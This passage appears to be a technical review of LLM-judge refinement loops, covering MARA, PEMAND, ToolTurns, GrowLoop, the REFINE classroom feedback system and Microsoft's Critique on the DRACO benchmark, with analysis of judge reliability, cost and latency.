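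Jeong and colleagues also compared the planner with random and ideal choices in only 20 conversations. The overall scores below are calculated from the published criteria.

| Choice of refiners | Overall score | Average number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 49 | 1.0 |
| Random | 62 | 2.0 |
| MARA's planner | 69 | 4.4 |
| Ideal | 87 | 3.0 |

The random version used fewer than half as many agents as MARA, so its lower score could reflect less refinement instead of worse choices.

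The researchers found the ideal result by trying all 15 possible sequences of one or more of the three refiners on each query and keeping the one with the best result. This is a form of best-of-N, in which a system produces many versions and keeps the one the judge prefers. If the same judge's scores both select the winner and measure it, some of the 18-point gap is luck in the scoring. A real planner has to choose a sequence before seeing any results, and probably could not close the whole gap.

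### Other explanations for the gain

The stronger fact refiner accounts for part of MARA's advantage. On FoCus, MARA gained 17.8 points over no refinement, while MARA*, which uses the same model throughout, gained 12.1, so the stronger model contributed about a third of the improvement. On INSCIT it contributed nearly two thirds. MARA* beat Self-Refine by only 1.8 points on PersonaChat, but by 21.7 on FoCus.

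MARA* also scored about the same on FoCus as the fact refiner working alone, and only 1.3 points above the single general refiner. The paper does not state which model ran the general refiner. If it was Claude 3 Sonnet, most of the benefit came from refining the reply at all, rather than from dividing the work between several agents.

Refinement helped even when a better model wrote the first reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored about 63.5 on FoCus, while MARA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role scored about 86. MARA also improved replies from GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Jeong and colleagues expect MARA to help future models as well, but these results cannot establish that because all these models date from 2024.

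The persona refiner sees the user's profile, but the responding agent does not, and the judge uses the profile in its scoring. Some of the gain in engagingness could come from the profile itself. A fairer baseline would include the profile in the first prompt, similar to how RefineBench tested giving a generator the checklist without a judge's verdicts. The paper does not include the baselines' prompts, so it is unclear whether Self-Refine had the profile.

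The researchers did not compare the systems at equal token use. MARA makes more than four calls per reply, compared with one for an unrefined reply, and the refiners also write out their checks and reasons. Since the refiners work in sequence, the user waits for all of them. The paper reports the number of agents but not the tokens or time used, and does not test whether generating several drafts and picking one would produce better replies with the same number of tokens.

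### Whether these scores could control a gate

The judge's correlations with human raters ranged from 0.35 for naturalness to 0.58 for engagingness. This was enough to compare systems by their average scores over hundreds of replies, where random errors largely cancel out. On FoCus, the judge and the raters ranked the five systems almost identically, differing only on whether SPP was slightly better or slightly worse than no refinement. A gate has to act on one reply at a time, so it can't rely on averaging to reduce these errors.

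Suppose half of all drafts are bad, quality and scores both follow a bell curve, and the gate rejects the lower-scoring half. If the rank correlation between scores and quality were 0.35, the gate would reject about 62% of the bad drafts and 38% of the good ones. At 0.58, it would reject about 70% of the bad drafts and 30% of the good ones. Rejecting half the drafts at random would remove 50% of each.

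With the repair and damage rates assumed earlier (f = 0.5 and b = 0.2), one round with these gates would raise the share of good drafts from 50% to about 62% or 65%. Revising every draft would also give 65%, so when half the drafts are bad, a gate this weak would save model calls but produce no better replies than revising everything.

A judge screening replies in a live system would probably give less reliable scores than these. The G-Eval judge, like the RefineBench judge, had help that a live system would often lack. It was given a reference answer for comparison and, where available, the relevant fact.

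A better judge could help more than the one in the MARA experiment, which had a correlation of 0.48. *ChatEval* (2023) lists an average correlation of 0.588 for G-Eval with GPT-4 on another set of conversations. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with people on a different test. Small judges can be much worse. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found rank correlations of only 0.26 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.30 for Qwen2.5-7B. These two models also scored replies an average of 23.0 and 9.5 points higher than people did, which would make a fixed threshold too lenient.

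Even a respectable correlation can overstate how well a judge chooses between versions of the same reply. A judge can achieve a good overall correlation by giving higher scores to all the answers to easy questions. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this with GPT-5 as the judge and four candidate replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation with reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring reply achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

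Ties caused much of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two similar replies often received the same score. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two replies directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% for separate scores on the same pairs. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad reply, which made the choice easier. A direct comparison is still likely to work better than two separate scores for a system choosing between releasing a draft and releasing its revision.

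## Judges that check each turn of a conversation between agents

MARA's refiners all work on a single reply. Other systems place a judge between the turns of a conversation to stop early mistakes from spreading. *PEMAND* (Sun, Sameen and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of this design for simulated households.

### PEMAND: a moderator for simulated households

PEMAND predicts household decisions, such as how many trips a family makes in a day or whether it moves home. A language model plays each family member, using a profile based on survey data. The members first make separate proposals, then take turns discussing them until they agree, for up to five rounds. If they still disagree, the system takes the median of their final numbers or a majority vote.

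Another agent, the moderator, judges each utterance in the discussion before the other members see it. It gives a score from 1 to 3 on four criteria:

- **Persona consistency:** The speaker stays in character and fits their social and economic profile.
- **Constraint adherence:** The proposal respects the household's physical, financial and time limits.
- **Interaction validity:** The discussion is realistic and moves forward instead of going in circles.
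- **Decision quality:** The decision is logical and its arithmetic is correct.

An utterance enters the conversation only if it scores 3 on all four criteria. Otherwise the system discards it and generates another. Suppose two parents share one car, and one proposes that both drive to different workplaces at nine o'clock. The proposal may suit the speaker's character, but it fails on constraint adherence, so the system discards it before the other parent sees it.

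The moderator also writes a short reason for each rejection, but the published prompt for family members has no place for it. If the speaker does not receive the reason, each retry is a fresh attempt with no guidance on what to fix.

This gate can reject many acceptable utterances. If an acceptable utterance had an independent 90% chance of scoring 3 on each criterion, it would pass only 66% of the time, and the speaker would need 1.5 attempts on average. The paper gives neither a rejection rate nor a retry limit, so it is unclear what happens when a speaker keeps failing. *DischargeBench* (2026), which simulates conversations between patients and an AI that explains their hospital discharge, uses a more lenient gate. Its overseer accepts patient turns with minor or moderate faults and returns a correction. It discards only severe failures and allows two retries before a hard stop.

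### What the moderator adds

Sun and colleagues tested the parts of PEMAND on a 2023 travel survey from the Puget Sound region around Seattle. The table shows the average error in the predicted number of daily trips and how often the prediction was within two trips of the actual number.

| Version | Average error | Within two trips |
|---|---|---|
| Separate proposals, no extra training | 3.70 | 51% |
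| Separate proposals, trained members | 3.10 | 56% |
| Discussion without a moderator | 3.05 | 58% |
| Discussion with a moderator | 2.59 | 64% |
| Discussion with a moderator and further training | 1.99 | 78% |

Discussion alone barely helped. Sun and colleagues explain that invalid proposals could spread through the conversation and distort the final decision. Adding the moderator reduced the error by 15%, bringing it below the 2.75 error of a random forest, a conventional statistical method that doesn't use a language model.

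The further training brought a larger improvement than the moderator did. For each training household, the researchers ran several complete discussions and trained the members on the best one. They chose it with this reward:

r = −2 × (error in trips) + 0.5 × (average rubric score)

A discussion gained two points for coming one trip closer to the true answer, but only one point if every rubric score rose from 1 to 3. The known answers therefore had more influence than the judge on which discussions the members learned from.

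The moderator result is the most direct evidence here that checking turns can improve a conversation's outcome. But it measures how well the simulation predicts trips, not how good the conversation is. The paper also gives only one result per version, with no range across repeated runs.

A household in this survey took an average of 16.3 model calls and 22.5 seconds. Across all three surveys in the paper, the averages ranged from 12.7 to 17.9 calls and from 20 to 40 seconds. The paper does not report the moderator's share of the calls or time.

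### How well the moderator agrees with people

Four graduate students scored a sample of outputs with the same rubric. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between the judge and people was 0.567 for travel and 0.536 for moving home, up from 0.275 and 0.249 before additional training. The main text cites higher values, 0.698 and 0.851, as evidence that the judge is reliable, but an appendix shows that these measure agreement between the human raters.

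On the travel data, the judge agreed with people most on decision quality (0.749) and least on persona consistency (0.450). The students agreed with each other no better on that criterion (0.446), so it may be too vague for a strict gate.

The students also scored interaction validity and decision quality for whole discussions, but the moderator applies these criteria to single utterances. The students' agreement therefore does not show how accurately the moderator judges each utterance.

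In PEMAND's main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, played both the family members and the moderator. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that checkers often have the same information as the model they check, which limits what a check can establish. PEMAND's moderator reads the same profile and household facts as the speaker, so it can notice a proposal that contradicts them but not an error in the profile.

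### ToolTurns: repairing a turn instead of discarding it

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI agents use software tools to help a simulated user, who asks an initial question and two follow-ups. Before each follow-up enters the conversation, a checker looks for 11 kinds of fault, such as repetition, invented facts or ignoring what the assistant said. If it finds any, a fixer rewrites the message using the checker's report. The same model writes, checks and fixes the message, and the rewritten message is not checked again.

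*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) uses a similar method for simulated users of coding agents. The model that writes a user's reply also checks it for invented facts and violated instructions, and revises it if necessary.

Gholami and colleagues first compared three simulated users in 322 conversations each. GPT-4o mini also judged each conversation from 0 to 1.

| Simulated user | Overall score |
|---|---|
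| GPT-4o mini, no checking | 0.858 |
| Qwen3-32B, no checking | 0.862 |
| Qwen3-32B with checker and fixer | 0.871 |

The researchers do not treat the difference of 0.009 between the two Qwen versions as evidence that checking works. The fixer changes only some turns, so averaging over the conversation dilutes any effect. The judge may also miss real differences, because a simulated user can avoid mistakes by staying vague. Qwen's unchecked messages contained twice as many specific names and other concrete references as GPT-4o mini's, yet the two scored almost the same.

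Gholami and colleagues then ran the checker and fixer on all 1,272 user turns from the unchecked Qwen conversations, leaving the conversation before each turn unchanged. The checker flagged 543 turns, and the fixer changed 536 of them. A separate rule-based program counted 335 defects in the changed turns before revision and 197 afterwards, a reduction of 41%. The count fell in 167 turns, rose in 37 and stayed the same in 332.

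The software rules look for some of the same faults as the checker, so the researchers also ran a blind human comparison of 120 randomly chosen pairs of original and revised turns. The revised turn won in 76 pairs, or 63% (95% confidence interval 54% to 72%). The benefit depended on which faults the checker had reported. Turns with several faults appear in more than one row.

| Fault reported | Revision preferred |
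|---|---|
| Ignored what the assistant had said | 26 of 34 |
| Repetition | 13 of 17 |
| Failed to move the task forward | 34 of 45 |
| Formulaic phrasing only | 27 of 47 |
| Too long | 5 of 19 |

Revisions usually helped when the original had a substantive fault. When the only fault was formulaic phrasing, as in about 40% of flagged turns, the results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Revisions prompted by excessive length usually lost to the originals, perhaps because the fixer cut useful content. A developer could therefore save calls and improve the results by having the judge ignore these last two faults.

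Writing, checking and fixing these turns would take 3,087 calls, compared with 1,272 for writing alone. That is about 2.4 calls per turn.

The turn-by-turn test does not show whether stopping an early error helps later turns, because the researchers did not continue the conversations after each revision. Their transcripts do show how errors spread. In one, the simulated user invented the date and opponent of a basketball game. The checker missed the error, and the rest of the conversation built on the invented game. In another, the assistant made up a schedule, and both follow-up questions were about a game on that schedule. The checker could not have stopped this because it examines only the user's turns.

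### GrowLoop: sending back a finished conversation

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) judges complete conversations instead of individual turns. The system, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, creates conversations for testing how humanlike chatbots sound. One agent writes a conversation, and a critic reviews it against a checklist. The critic returns flawed conversations to the writer for up to three rounds of revision. The paper does not make clear whether the system keeps conversations that are still flawed after the third round.

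Since one agent writes both sides, the number of calls does not depend on the length of the conversation. A conversation that uses all three rounds needs seven calls, not counting the planning steps.

Lin and colleagues tested the critic by having four models of known relative strength respond to the generated conversations. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the models' scores followed the expected order. With neither the critic nor the two other quality controls, tau was 0.28. The critic alone raised it to 0.48, and all three controls together raised it to 0.713. The full system kept replacing weak conversations until tau passed 0.7, so the last figure is partly a result of the design.

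These figures show that the critic helped produce conversations that distinguish between models, which is useful for a benchmark, but they do not show that the conversations became more natural or helpful.

In *AgenticAI-DialogGen* (2026), a validator scores the finished conversation and lists its problems, and another agent rewrites it if the scores are too low. If the rewrite has missing turns or an unreadable format, the system keeps the original. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) describes a system that filters finished conversations without revising them. A conversation must pass four software checks and two checks by an LLM judge to enter the dataset.

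Rewriting a whole conversation is less suitable for a simulation like PEMAND, because it would replace a negotiation between separate agents with one model's account of how the family might have reached a decision.

### A 12-turn exchange judged both ways

If agents produce a 12-turn conversation with one model call per turn, judging every turn raises the total from 12 calls to 24, while judging only the finished transcript raises it to 13.

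The difference in how much the judges read is larger. A turn judge needs the earlier turns for context, so in a 12-turn conversation it reads one turn the first time, two the second, and so on up to 12, for a total of 78. A transcript judge reads only 12. For n turns, the totals are n(n + 1)/2 and n, so doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the reading for a turn judge.

Giving the judge less context saves tokens but can cause mistakes. In one ToolTurns conversation, an assistant correctly reported a wallet balance from a tool. When the user asked for a breakdown, a second tool returned an empty list, and the assistant repeated the earlier figures. The judge, which saw only the part of the conversation about the breakdown, called the figures fabricated. The assistant should have addressed the conflict between the tools, but feedback that it had invented the figures would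 have been wrong.

Retries change the comparison between judging each turn and judging the whole transcript. This example assumes that each turn has an independent chance of containing an error and that the judge, as in the first section, passes 90% of good work and rejects 60% of bad work. After a rejection, the turn-level system regenerates only the rejected turn, while the transcript-level system restarts the conversation. Both repeat this until the judge passes the output.

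| | Judge every turn | Judge once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Calls if everything passes first time | 24 | 13 |
| Average calls, 5% of turns contain errors | 27.4 | 19.4 |
| Accepted conversations with an error, 5% rate | 24% | 27% |
| Average calls, 15% of turns contain errors | 29.1 | 27.6 |
| Accepted conversations with an error, 15% rate | 60% | 73% |

When errors are rare, judging every turn takes 41% more calls than judging the whole transcript, for a small improvement. When errors are common, the two methods take almost the same number of calls and the turn judge leaves noticeably fewer faulty conversations, because each rejection wastes one turn instead of 12. The turn judge also rejects good output more often. If all 12 turns are good, it has a 72% chance of rejecting at least one, compared with a 10% chance that the transcript judge rejects the whole conversation.

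This comparison probably understates the benefit of checking turns because it leaves out any further mistakes that an early error causes. It also assumes that a judge can detect a bad turn as easily in a transcript as on its own, although long agent records are hard to diagnose, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out. On the other hand, a transcript-level system can need fewer calls than the table shows if it revises the conversation instead of restarting. One revision and a second judgment raise the total from 13 calls to only 15.

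Useful transcript feedback also has to identify where the problem began. *RankJudge* (2026) tests this by giving judges two conversations, one with a single flawed turn. A judge gets credit only if it chooses the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw. In a refinement loop, a judge that correctly rejects a conversation but blames the wrong turn could cause the generator to rewrite a good turn.

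### When every turn passes but the conversation fails

*Beyond Fluency* (2026) argues for checking every step of an agent's work instead of only the final output. But passing every check does not guarantee a good conversation. For example, agents playing family members could make sensible, polite points for five rounds without reaching a decision, and a judge that looks at one utterance at a time might find nothing wrong.

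In the main ToolTurns results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of individual requests but completed all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. If success on each request were independent, the second figure would be about 34%. These results are for requests, not single turns, but a small failure rate per turn can also produce a high failure rate for whole conversations.

A system can check each turn for clear errors, such as impossible facts, and then judge the complete conversation for progress and consistency. For the 12-turn example, this takes 25 calls if everything passes. None of the evaluations of the three main systems compared this combination with turn-level or transcript-level judging alone.

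### No evidence from live users

PEMAND simulates households, while ToolTurns and GrowLoop produce conversations for testing models. GrowLoop drew on 1,767 real conversations between users and an AI, but none of the three experiments tested its judge in a conversation with a live user. People took part only by rating or comparing text.

With a live user, a system can check and regenerate only its own side of the conversation. If the user and the chatbot alternate for 12 turns, the system makes 12 calls without retries, six to write its replies and six to judge them. The user waits for the judge before seeing each reply, and waits longer whenever the judge rejects one.

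## REFINE: one round of judge feedback in a live classroom

*REFINE* (Fawzi, Neshaei and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that students used to get feedback on their work in an undergraduate discrete mathematics course at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. A student uploads a handwritten solution and corrects the automatic transcription if necessary. A generator writes a report on the solution, a judge checks the report, and the generator can revise it before the student sees it. The student can then ask another agent questions about the report.

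### Sending back only the failed parts

The generator receives the question, the student's solution and a correct solution. Its report has five parts: a diagnosis of the student's current work, next steps for this task, a broader strategy, advice on planning and checking one's own work (self-regulation), and praise.

The judge answers yes or no on eight criteria. The diagnosis and the next steps each have one criterion for coverage (the report addresses the point) and one for correctness (the content is accurate and specific to the student's solution). For every "no", the judge explains the fault. The generator receives only these explanations, rewrites the failed parts and keeps the rest.

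Suppose a student has to prove that a binary tree with n branching points has n + 1 leaves. The proof must cover the simplest tree, a single leaf, and then show that the claim holds for any tree made by joining two smaller trees for which it holds. The student handles the single leaf correctly but then considers only trees whose left branch is a single leaf. The draft report fails to account for the student's opening line and recommends adding the single-leaf case. The judge marks the diagnosis and the next steps as incorrect and explains that the gap is in the second half of the proof. The generator rewrites those two parts of the report and leaves the other three unchanged.

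Leaving good parts alone limits the damage revision can do. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage by having Llama 3.1 8B answer 25,870 factual questions, then revise each answer using search results. Depending on the search method, revision corrected 18% to 26% of the wrong answers and made 6% to 7% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, rewriting a whole report with one bad part and four good ones would damage at least as many parts as it repaired. REFINE's repair rate should be higher, because its generator receives an explanation of each fault.

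*MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026) tested selective revision on questions about long earlier conversations. Its editor, GPT-5.6 Sol, can replace up to three short passages in an answer, and software keeps all other text unchanged. Compared with rewriting the whole answer, this raised word overlap with the reference answers by 0.8 points, but its effect on an LLM judge's scores was unclear. Using simple rules to select which answers to review cut revision calls from 2,046 to 938 and lowered the judge's score by only 0.7 points out of 100. Three rounds of unrestricted revision on every answer took 5,958 calls and scored 77.7, compared with 82.3 for no further revision.

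REFINE relies on the generator to preserve the parts that passed. Fawzi and colleagues report only net changes, so their results don't show how many of those parts were damaged in revision.

### One round and 20 rounds on stored solutions

Before the live study, the researchers tested the loop offline on 177 student solutions to one proof task. They compared three generators: GPT-5, the open model Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and a version of the smaller Qwen3-8B that they had trained to answer students' questions. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was the judge for all three. The table shows what one round changed in this test and which criteria the live system later used for revision.

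| Criterion | Change after one round offline | Used for revision in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | None, as every draft passed | No |
| Diagnosis: coverage | Small or not significant | No |
| Diagnosis: correctness | Significant gain for both Qwen models | Yes |
| Next steps: coverage | Small or not significant | No |
| Next steps: correctness | Small or not significant | Yes |
| Strategy | Small or not significant | No |
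| Self-regulation | Significant gain for all three models, and the largest overall | No |
| Praise | None, as every draft passed | No |

Revision can improve reports without producing a statistically significant result. The statistical test compares the number of reports that went from fail to pass with the number that went from pass to fail. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least six changes, even if all are in the same direction, and more after correction for testing several criteria. If nearly all drafts already pass, too few can improve to reach that number.

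With more rounds, GPT-5's reports met every criterion by round 6 and Qwen3-30B's by round 5. The weaker 8B model still fell short after 20 rounds, when 96.3% of its reports passed on the correctness of next steps and six or seven still contained advice the judge marked wrong.

Qwen3-30B may have finished before GPT-5 because it was also the judge and accepted its own style of report more readily. A difference of one round could equally be chance.

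### Use in class and before the exam

In the classroom study, 39 students used REFINE to work on a past exam question about structural induction, the proof method in the tree example. Students could later use the system for exam preparation, choosing any question from the past three years' exams. They generated 362 reports and asked follow-up questions about 99 of them.

Qwen3-30B wrote the reports in both settings. To keep waits short, the system allowed one round and revised only for the correctness of the diagnosis and the next steps. It did not revise for self-regulation, the criterion that had gained most from one round offline.

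After the classroom study, the judge found the diagnosis and next steps correct in more than 93% of reports. All reports covered both subjects. They consistently passed on clarity and praise, often on strategy, and less often on self-regulation. The pattern was similar during exam preparation. Fawzi and colleagues do not give the judge's verdicts on the live drafts before revision, so these figures cannot show how much the round of feedback improved the reports.

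Students in the class rated the reports 4.1 out of 5 for correctness, 4.2 for relevance, and 3.9 each for usefulness and actionability. These ratings are also weak evidence of quality. *Can students judge like experts?* (Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser, 2026) studied 472 science and engineering students and found that their ratings of feedback depended largely on how credible they considered its source, not on its quality.

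Correctness was still a sensible priority for the single round, because mistakes in a report can carry over into the later conversation. Students discussed a part of the proof 89% of the time when a report highlighted it, compared with 51% when it did not. Some of this difference may arise because reports highlight the parts that students already find difficult.

REFINE did not use judge feedback to revise its answers to follow-up questions. A separate GPT-4.1 judge later rated as correct 93.6% of the answers given in class and 86.7% of those given during exam preparation, when students asked about a wider range of problems.

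### How long a student waits

Qwen3-30B produced 21.5 tokens a second on two Nvidia A100 processors. The paper does not give the length of the reports or the time students waited, but assumed lengths show the scale of the delay. A 600-token revision, or roughly 450 words, takes

600 / 21.5 ≈ 28 seconds

before any time for judging. If the draft also has 600 tokens and each judgment has 300, the totals are as follows.

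| Work before the student sees the report | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 600 | 28 seconds |
| Draft and one judgment, with no revision needed | 900 | 42 seconds |
| Draft and one full round | 1,500 | 70 seconds |
| Draft and five rounds | 5,100 | About 4 minutes |
| Draft and 20 rounds | 18,600 | About 14 minutes |

Actual waits were probably longer, because this model writes out its reasoning before each answer. An extra 1,000 reasoning tokens per call would add 140 seconds to a single round of draft, judgment and revision, bringing it to three and a half minutes. If many students submitted work at once, sharing the processors could slow the system further.

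Selective revision could save time as well as protect good text. If the generator rewrote only the 150-token part that failed and software copied the rest, the revision would take about 7 seconds instead of 28.

A judge that rejects good reports makes students wait for nothing. If 7% of reports are faulty, and the judge rejects 75% of those and 5% of the good ones, nearly half of its rejections are false alarms. This problem was much worse at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) had a second model re-examine 140,000 failures that the company's judges had reported, and it confirmed only 6% of them.

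MagicSchool's judges check the quality of replies after they are sent. After the company changed some judge models, made the rubrics more lenient, and required several judgments to agree on a failure for many criteria, the share of flags that were genuine rose from 0.6% to 49%. Judging stops at the first passing verdict, so most good output still needs only one judgment. In REFINE, a second 14-second judgment could sometimes prevent an unnecessary 28-second revision, but it would also let more faulty reports through.

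### Whether passing the judge means a better report

As in RefineBench, the same judge guides the revisions and measures the improvement, so a score of 100% means only that the output meets that judge's criteria.

Repeated judging can raise the score even when the reports do not improve. Suppose the generator cannot fix a certain fault, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing it each time. Six rounds and a final check give the judge seven chances to miss the fault, so the probability that it passes the report at least once is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. After 20 rounds and a final check, the probability is 89%. A real judge's mistakes are not fully independent, since a judge that catches a fault once is more likely to catch it again, but each round still gives a faulty report another chance to pass.

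The main reply to this objection is that the judge agreed with experts. Two experts labelled 25 reports, and the judge assessed each report five times. The judge's mean kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, was 0.95, close to the agreement between the experts themselves (at least 0.92 on every criterion). On the hardest criterion, the correctness of next steps, the judge's kappa was 0.77. These figures are far better than those for PEMAND's moderator, but a sample of 25 is small. If the experts rejected four reports and the judge missed one of them, kappa would be 0.83, even though the judge had accepted a quarter of the faulty reports. If the judge also wrongly rejected one good report, kappa would be 0.70.

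Easy criteria also raise the average kappa. Kappa was 1.00 for clarity, praise and both coverage criteria, and without these four the mean is about 0.90. The judge passed every report in the offline test on clarity and praise, so if the 25 reports came from that test, agreement on those two criteria does not show that the judge could recognise a failure. Further checks on live reports gave kappas above 0.83 in class and at least 0.75 during exam preparation. A harder test would sample only reports that passed after several rejections, because those are the most likely to contain faults the judge missed.

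Other research shows that student proofs are difficult to assess. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, had the older model o3-mini grade 30 submissions from a proof-based course at a US university. It agreed with graduate teaching assistants on 67% of the grades for solution quality, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on 87%. On the last of five linked subproblems, the figures were 33% and 93%. The model often found real mistakes but penalised them too heavily, and it marked students down for omitting steps that the course didn't require.

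REFINE's judge assesses a report rather than a proof, but it must understand the proof to tell whether the report's diagnosis is right. Fawzi and colleagues mention a correct solution among the generator's inputs but not among the judge's. Without a correct solution, the judge would have to determine on its own whether the student's argument holds.

People were more involved in measuring the results of an earlier system that REFINE builds on. In *From First Draft to Final Insight*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write, judge and revise feedback on 208 quiz answers from a graduate course. The feedback correctly assessed 82% to 93% of the answers before revision, depending on the prompt, and 95% to 98% after one round. Research assistants scored the first versions themselves, but for the revised versions they checked GPT-4o's verdicts, which may have influenced their scores.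 The judge was right 98% of the time on whether feedback gave students something to act on, but only 71% of the time on whether it promoted independence.

The best evidence that yes/no verdicts can improve output by an outside standard comes from programming. In *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs that combined several software tools. A judge marked each criterion pass or fail, with reasons, and each program ran only once, after the last revision. A program succeeded if it produced the correct result, so the judge had no part in the final scoring. Average success across seven models was 62% for first attempts, 64% with free-form criticism, 78% with a fixed rubric and 86% with a rubric written for each task. About 90% of tasks finished within two rounds.

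This supports REFINE's use of separate verdicts and suggests that rubrics tailored to each exam question might work better than its fixed rubric. However, the programming judge could compare each program with the tools' documentation. When the documentation gave wrong parameter names, the loop became a disadvantage.

### What a live comparison would need

REFINE had no live control group that received unrevised reports, and Fawzi and colleagues did not measure learning. Their study shows that a class can use such a system, but not that the extra round helped the students.

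A randomised study could test this. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal (2026) randomly gave students written hints, failing test cases or no AI feedback after incorrect submissions. Written hints were associated with higher completion rates and faster progress to a correct solution. For REFINE, students would randomly receive either the first draft of a report or the revised version, then correct their proofs. Graders would mark the corrected proofs without knowing which version each student had received.

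Such a trial should also record the reports' length, because a revision that adds missing advice can satisfy a rubric while giving students more to read. *It's Complicated* (2026) reports that longer AI feedback in a live web development course was followed by less correct submissions, although the study could not establish that length was the cause.

The trial would need more students than REFINE's classroom study had. With 39 students in two equal groups, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, a very large effect for one revision of a report. Since some first drafts would pass without revision, the average difference between the groups would probably be much smaller.

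## Microsoft's Critique and Anthropic's evaluator agent

A student using REFINE probably waits a minute or more for a short report. In March 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic each described a system for much larger tasks, where users already expect a delay. Microsoft's system reviews research reports, and Anthropic's tests software built by another agent. Both use separate agents for generation and evaluation, as in the evaluator-optimizer pattern.

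### Critique: one model drafts and another rewrites

Researcher is an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files, then writes a report with citations. With the Critique feature, a GPT model from OpenAI plans the research, runs the searches and writes a draft. A Claude model from Anthropic then reviews the draft and writes an improved version for the user. gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on a Microsoft blog, lists three review criteria:

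- **Source reliability:** The report relies on reputable sources that suit the subject and that a reader can verify.
- **Completeness:** The report fully answers the request and offers relevant insights.
- **Evidence grounding:** Every key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source.

The reviewer makes the changes itself, like MARA's refiners, so the drafting model receives no feedback. The reviewer is supposed to strengthen the report without becoming a second author, but Microsoft does not explain what prevents it from rewriting too much. Microsoft's *MC1265765* (2026), a notice to administrators, describes Critique as a "second reasoning pass". Microsoft mentions no passing score, no further rounds and no check of the rewritten report.

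Microsoft announced a second feature, Council, at the same time. In Council, a GPT model and a Claude model each write a full report, and a judge model summarises where the reports agree and differ. Council does not revise either report, so the user has to settle any disagreement.

Critique is still a preview. Users need a Copilot licence and membership in Frontier (Microsoft's early-access programme), and their administrator must allow Anthropic's models. In April, Microsoft (2026) planned to make Critique generally available in July, but the current roadmap entry, Microsoft's *RM558538* (2026), gives December and still lists the feature as "in development". In the spring, Critique ran automatically for organisations that had enabled Anthropic's models, but Microsoft now instructs users to select it from a menu.

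### What the DRACO result compares

Microsoft tested Critique on *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, which sells a competing research product. The benchmark contains 100 research tasks in 10 domains, including finance, law and medicine. Experts wrote a separate rubric for each task with help from a language model. The rubrics have an average of 39.3 criteria, about half of which check facts.

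An LLM judge decides whether a report meets each criterion. Criteria for good qualities have positive weights, and criteria for faults have negative ones. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights, and is limited to between 0% and 100%. If the positive weights add up to 100, a report that meets positive criteria worth 70 but has a fault weighted −25 scores 45%.

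Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the DRACO paper. gauravanand also expresses this as a 13.88% improvement over Perplexity's score of 50.4, so Researcher scored about 57.4. If the stated standard error of 1.90 points applies to the difference between the products, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.3 to 10.7 points.

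These scores come from GPT-5.2, the strictest of three judges in the DRACO paper. The other two gave much higher scores to the same systems:

| System | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with Critique | About 57.4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 50.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 42.7 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
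| Gemini Deep Research | 37.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 31.7 | 52.1 | 49.4 |

Perplexity was not ahead of Researcher, even though its headline score of 70.5 is higher than Researcher's 57.4. The size of a lead also depends on the judge. Perplexity's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is 10.7 points with Gemini as the judge, 7.7 with GPT-5.2 and 5.4 with Sonnet, so Critique's lead might be larger or smaller with a different judge.

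GPT-5.2 comes from the same company as the model that drafts Researcher's reports, so it could be biased towards them. The table shows little sign that it favours OpenAI's products. It scored OpenAI's o3 system 20.4 points lower than Gemini did, and Perplexity's system 20.1 points lower. Sonnet, however, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score 10.3 points higher than Gemini did and o3 a score 2.7 points lower, which is consistent with a preference for writing by a model from its own family.

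The benchmark may also be slightly harder for Perplexity than for its competitors. The tasks started as real requests where Perplexity's users had disliked the answer. During development, about 45% of the tasks went back to the experts for revision because Perplexity Deep Research had scored above 90% on them. Microsoft took Perplexity's score from the paper and ran only its own system.

Even a fair comparison of these two products could not show what the review step contributes, because they use different models, search tools and instructions. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, Perplexity's product scored 7.7 points higher than the same Claude model did with basic search and code tools. Differences in how a product organises its research can therefore produce a gap as large as Critique's lead.

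### Researcher with and without Critique

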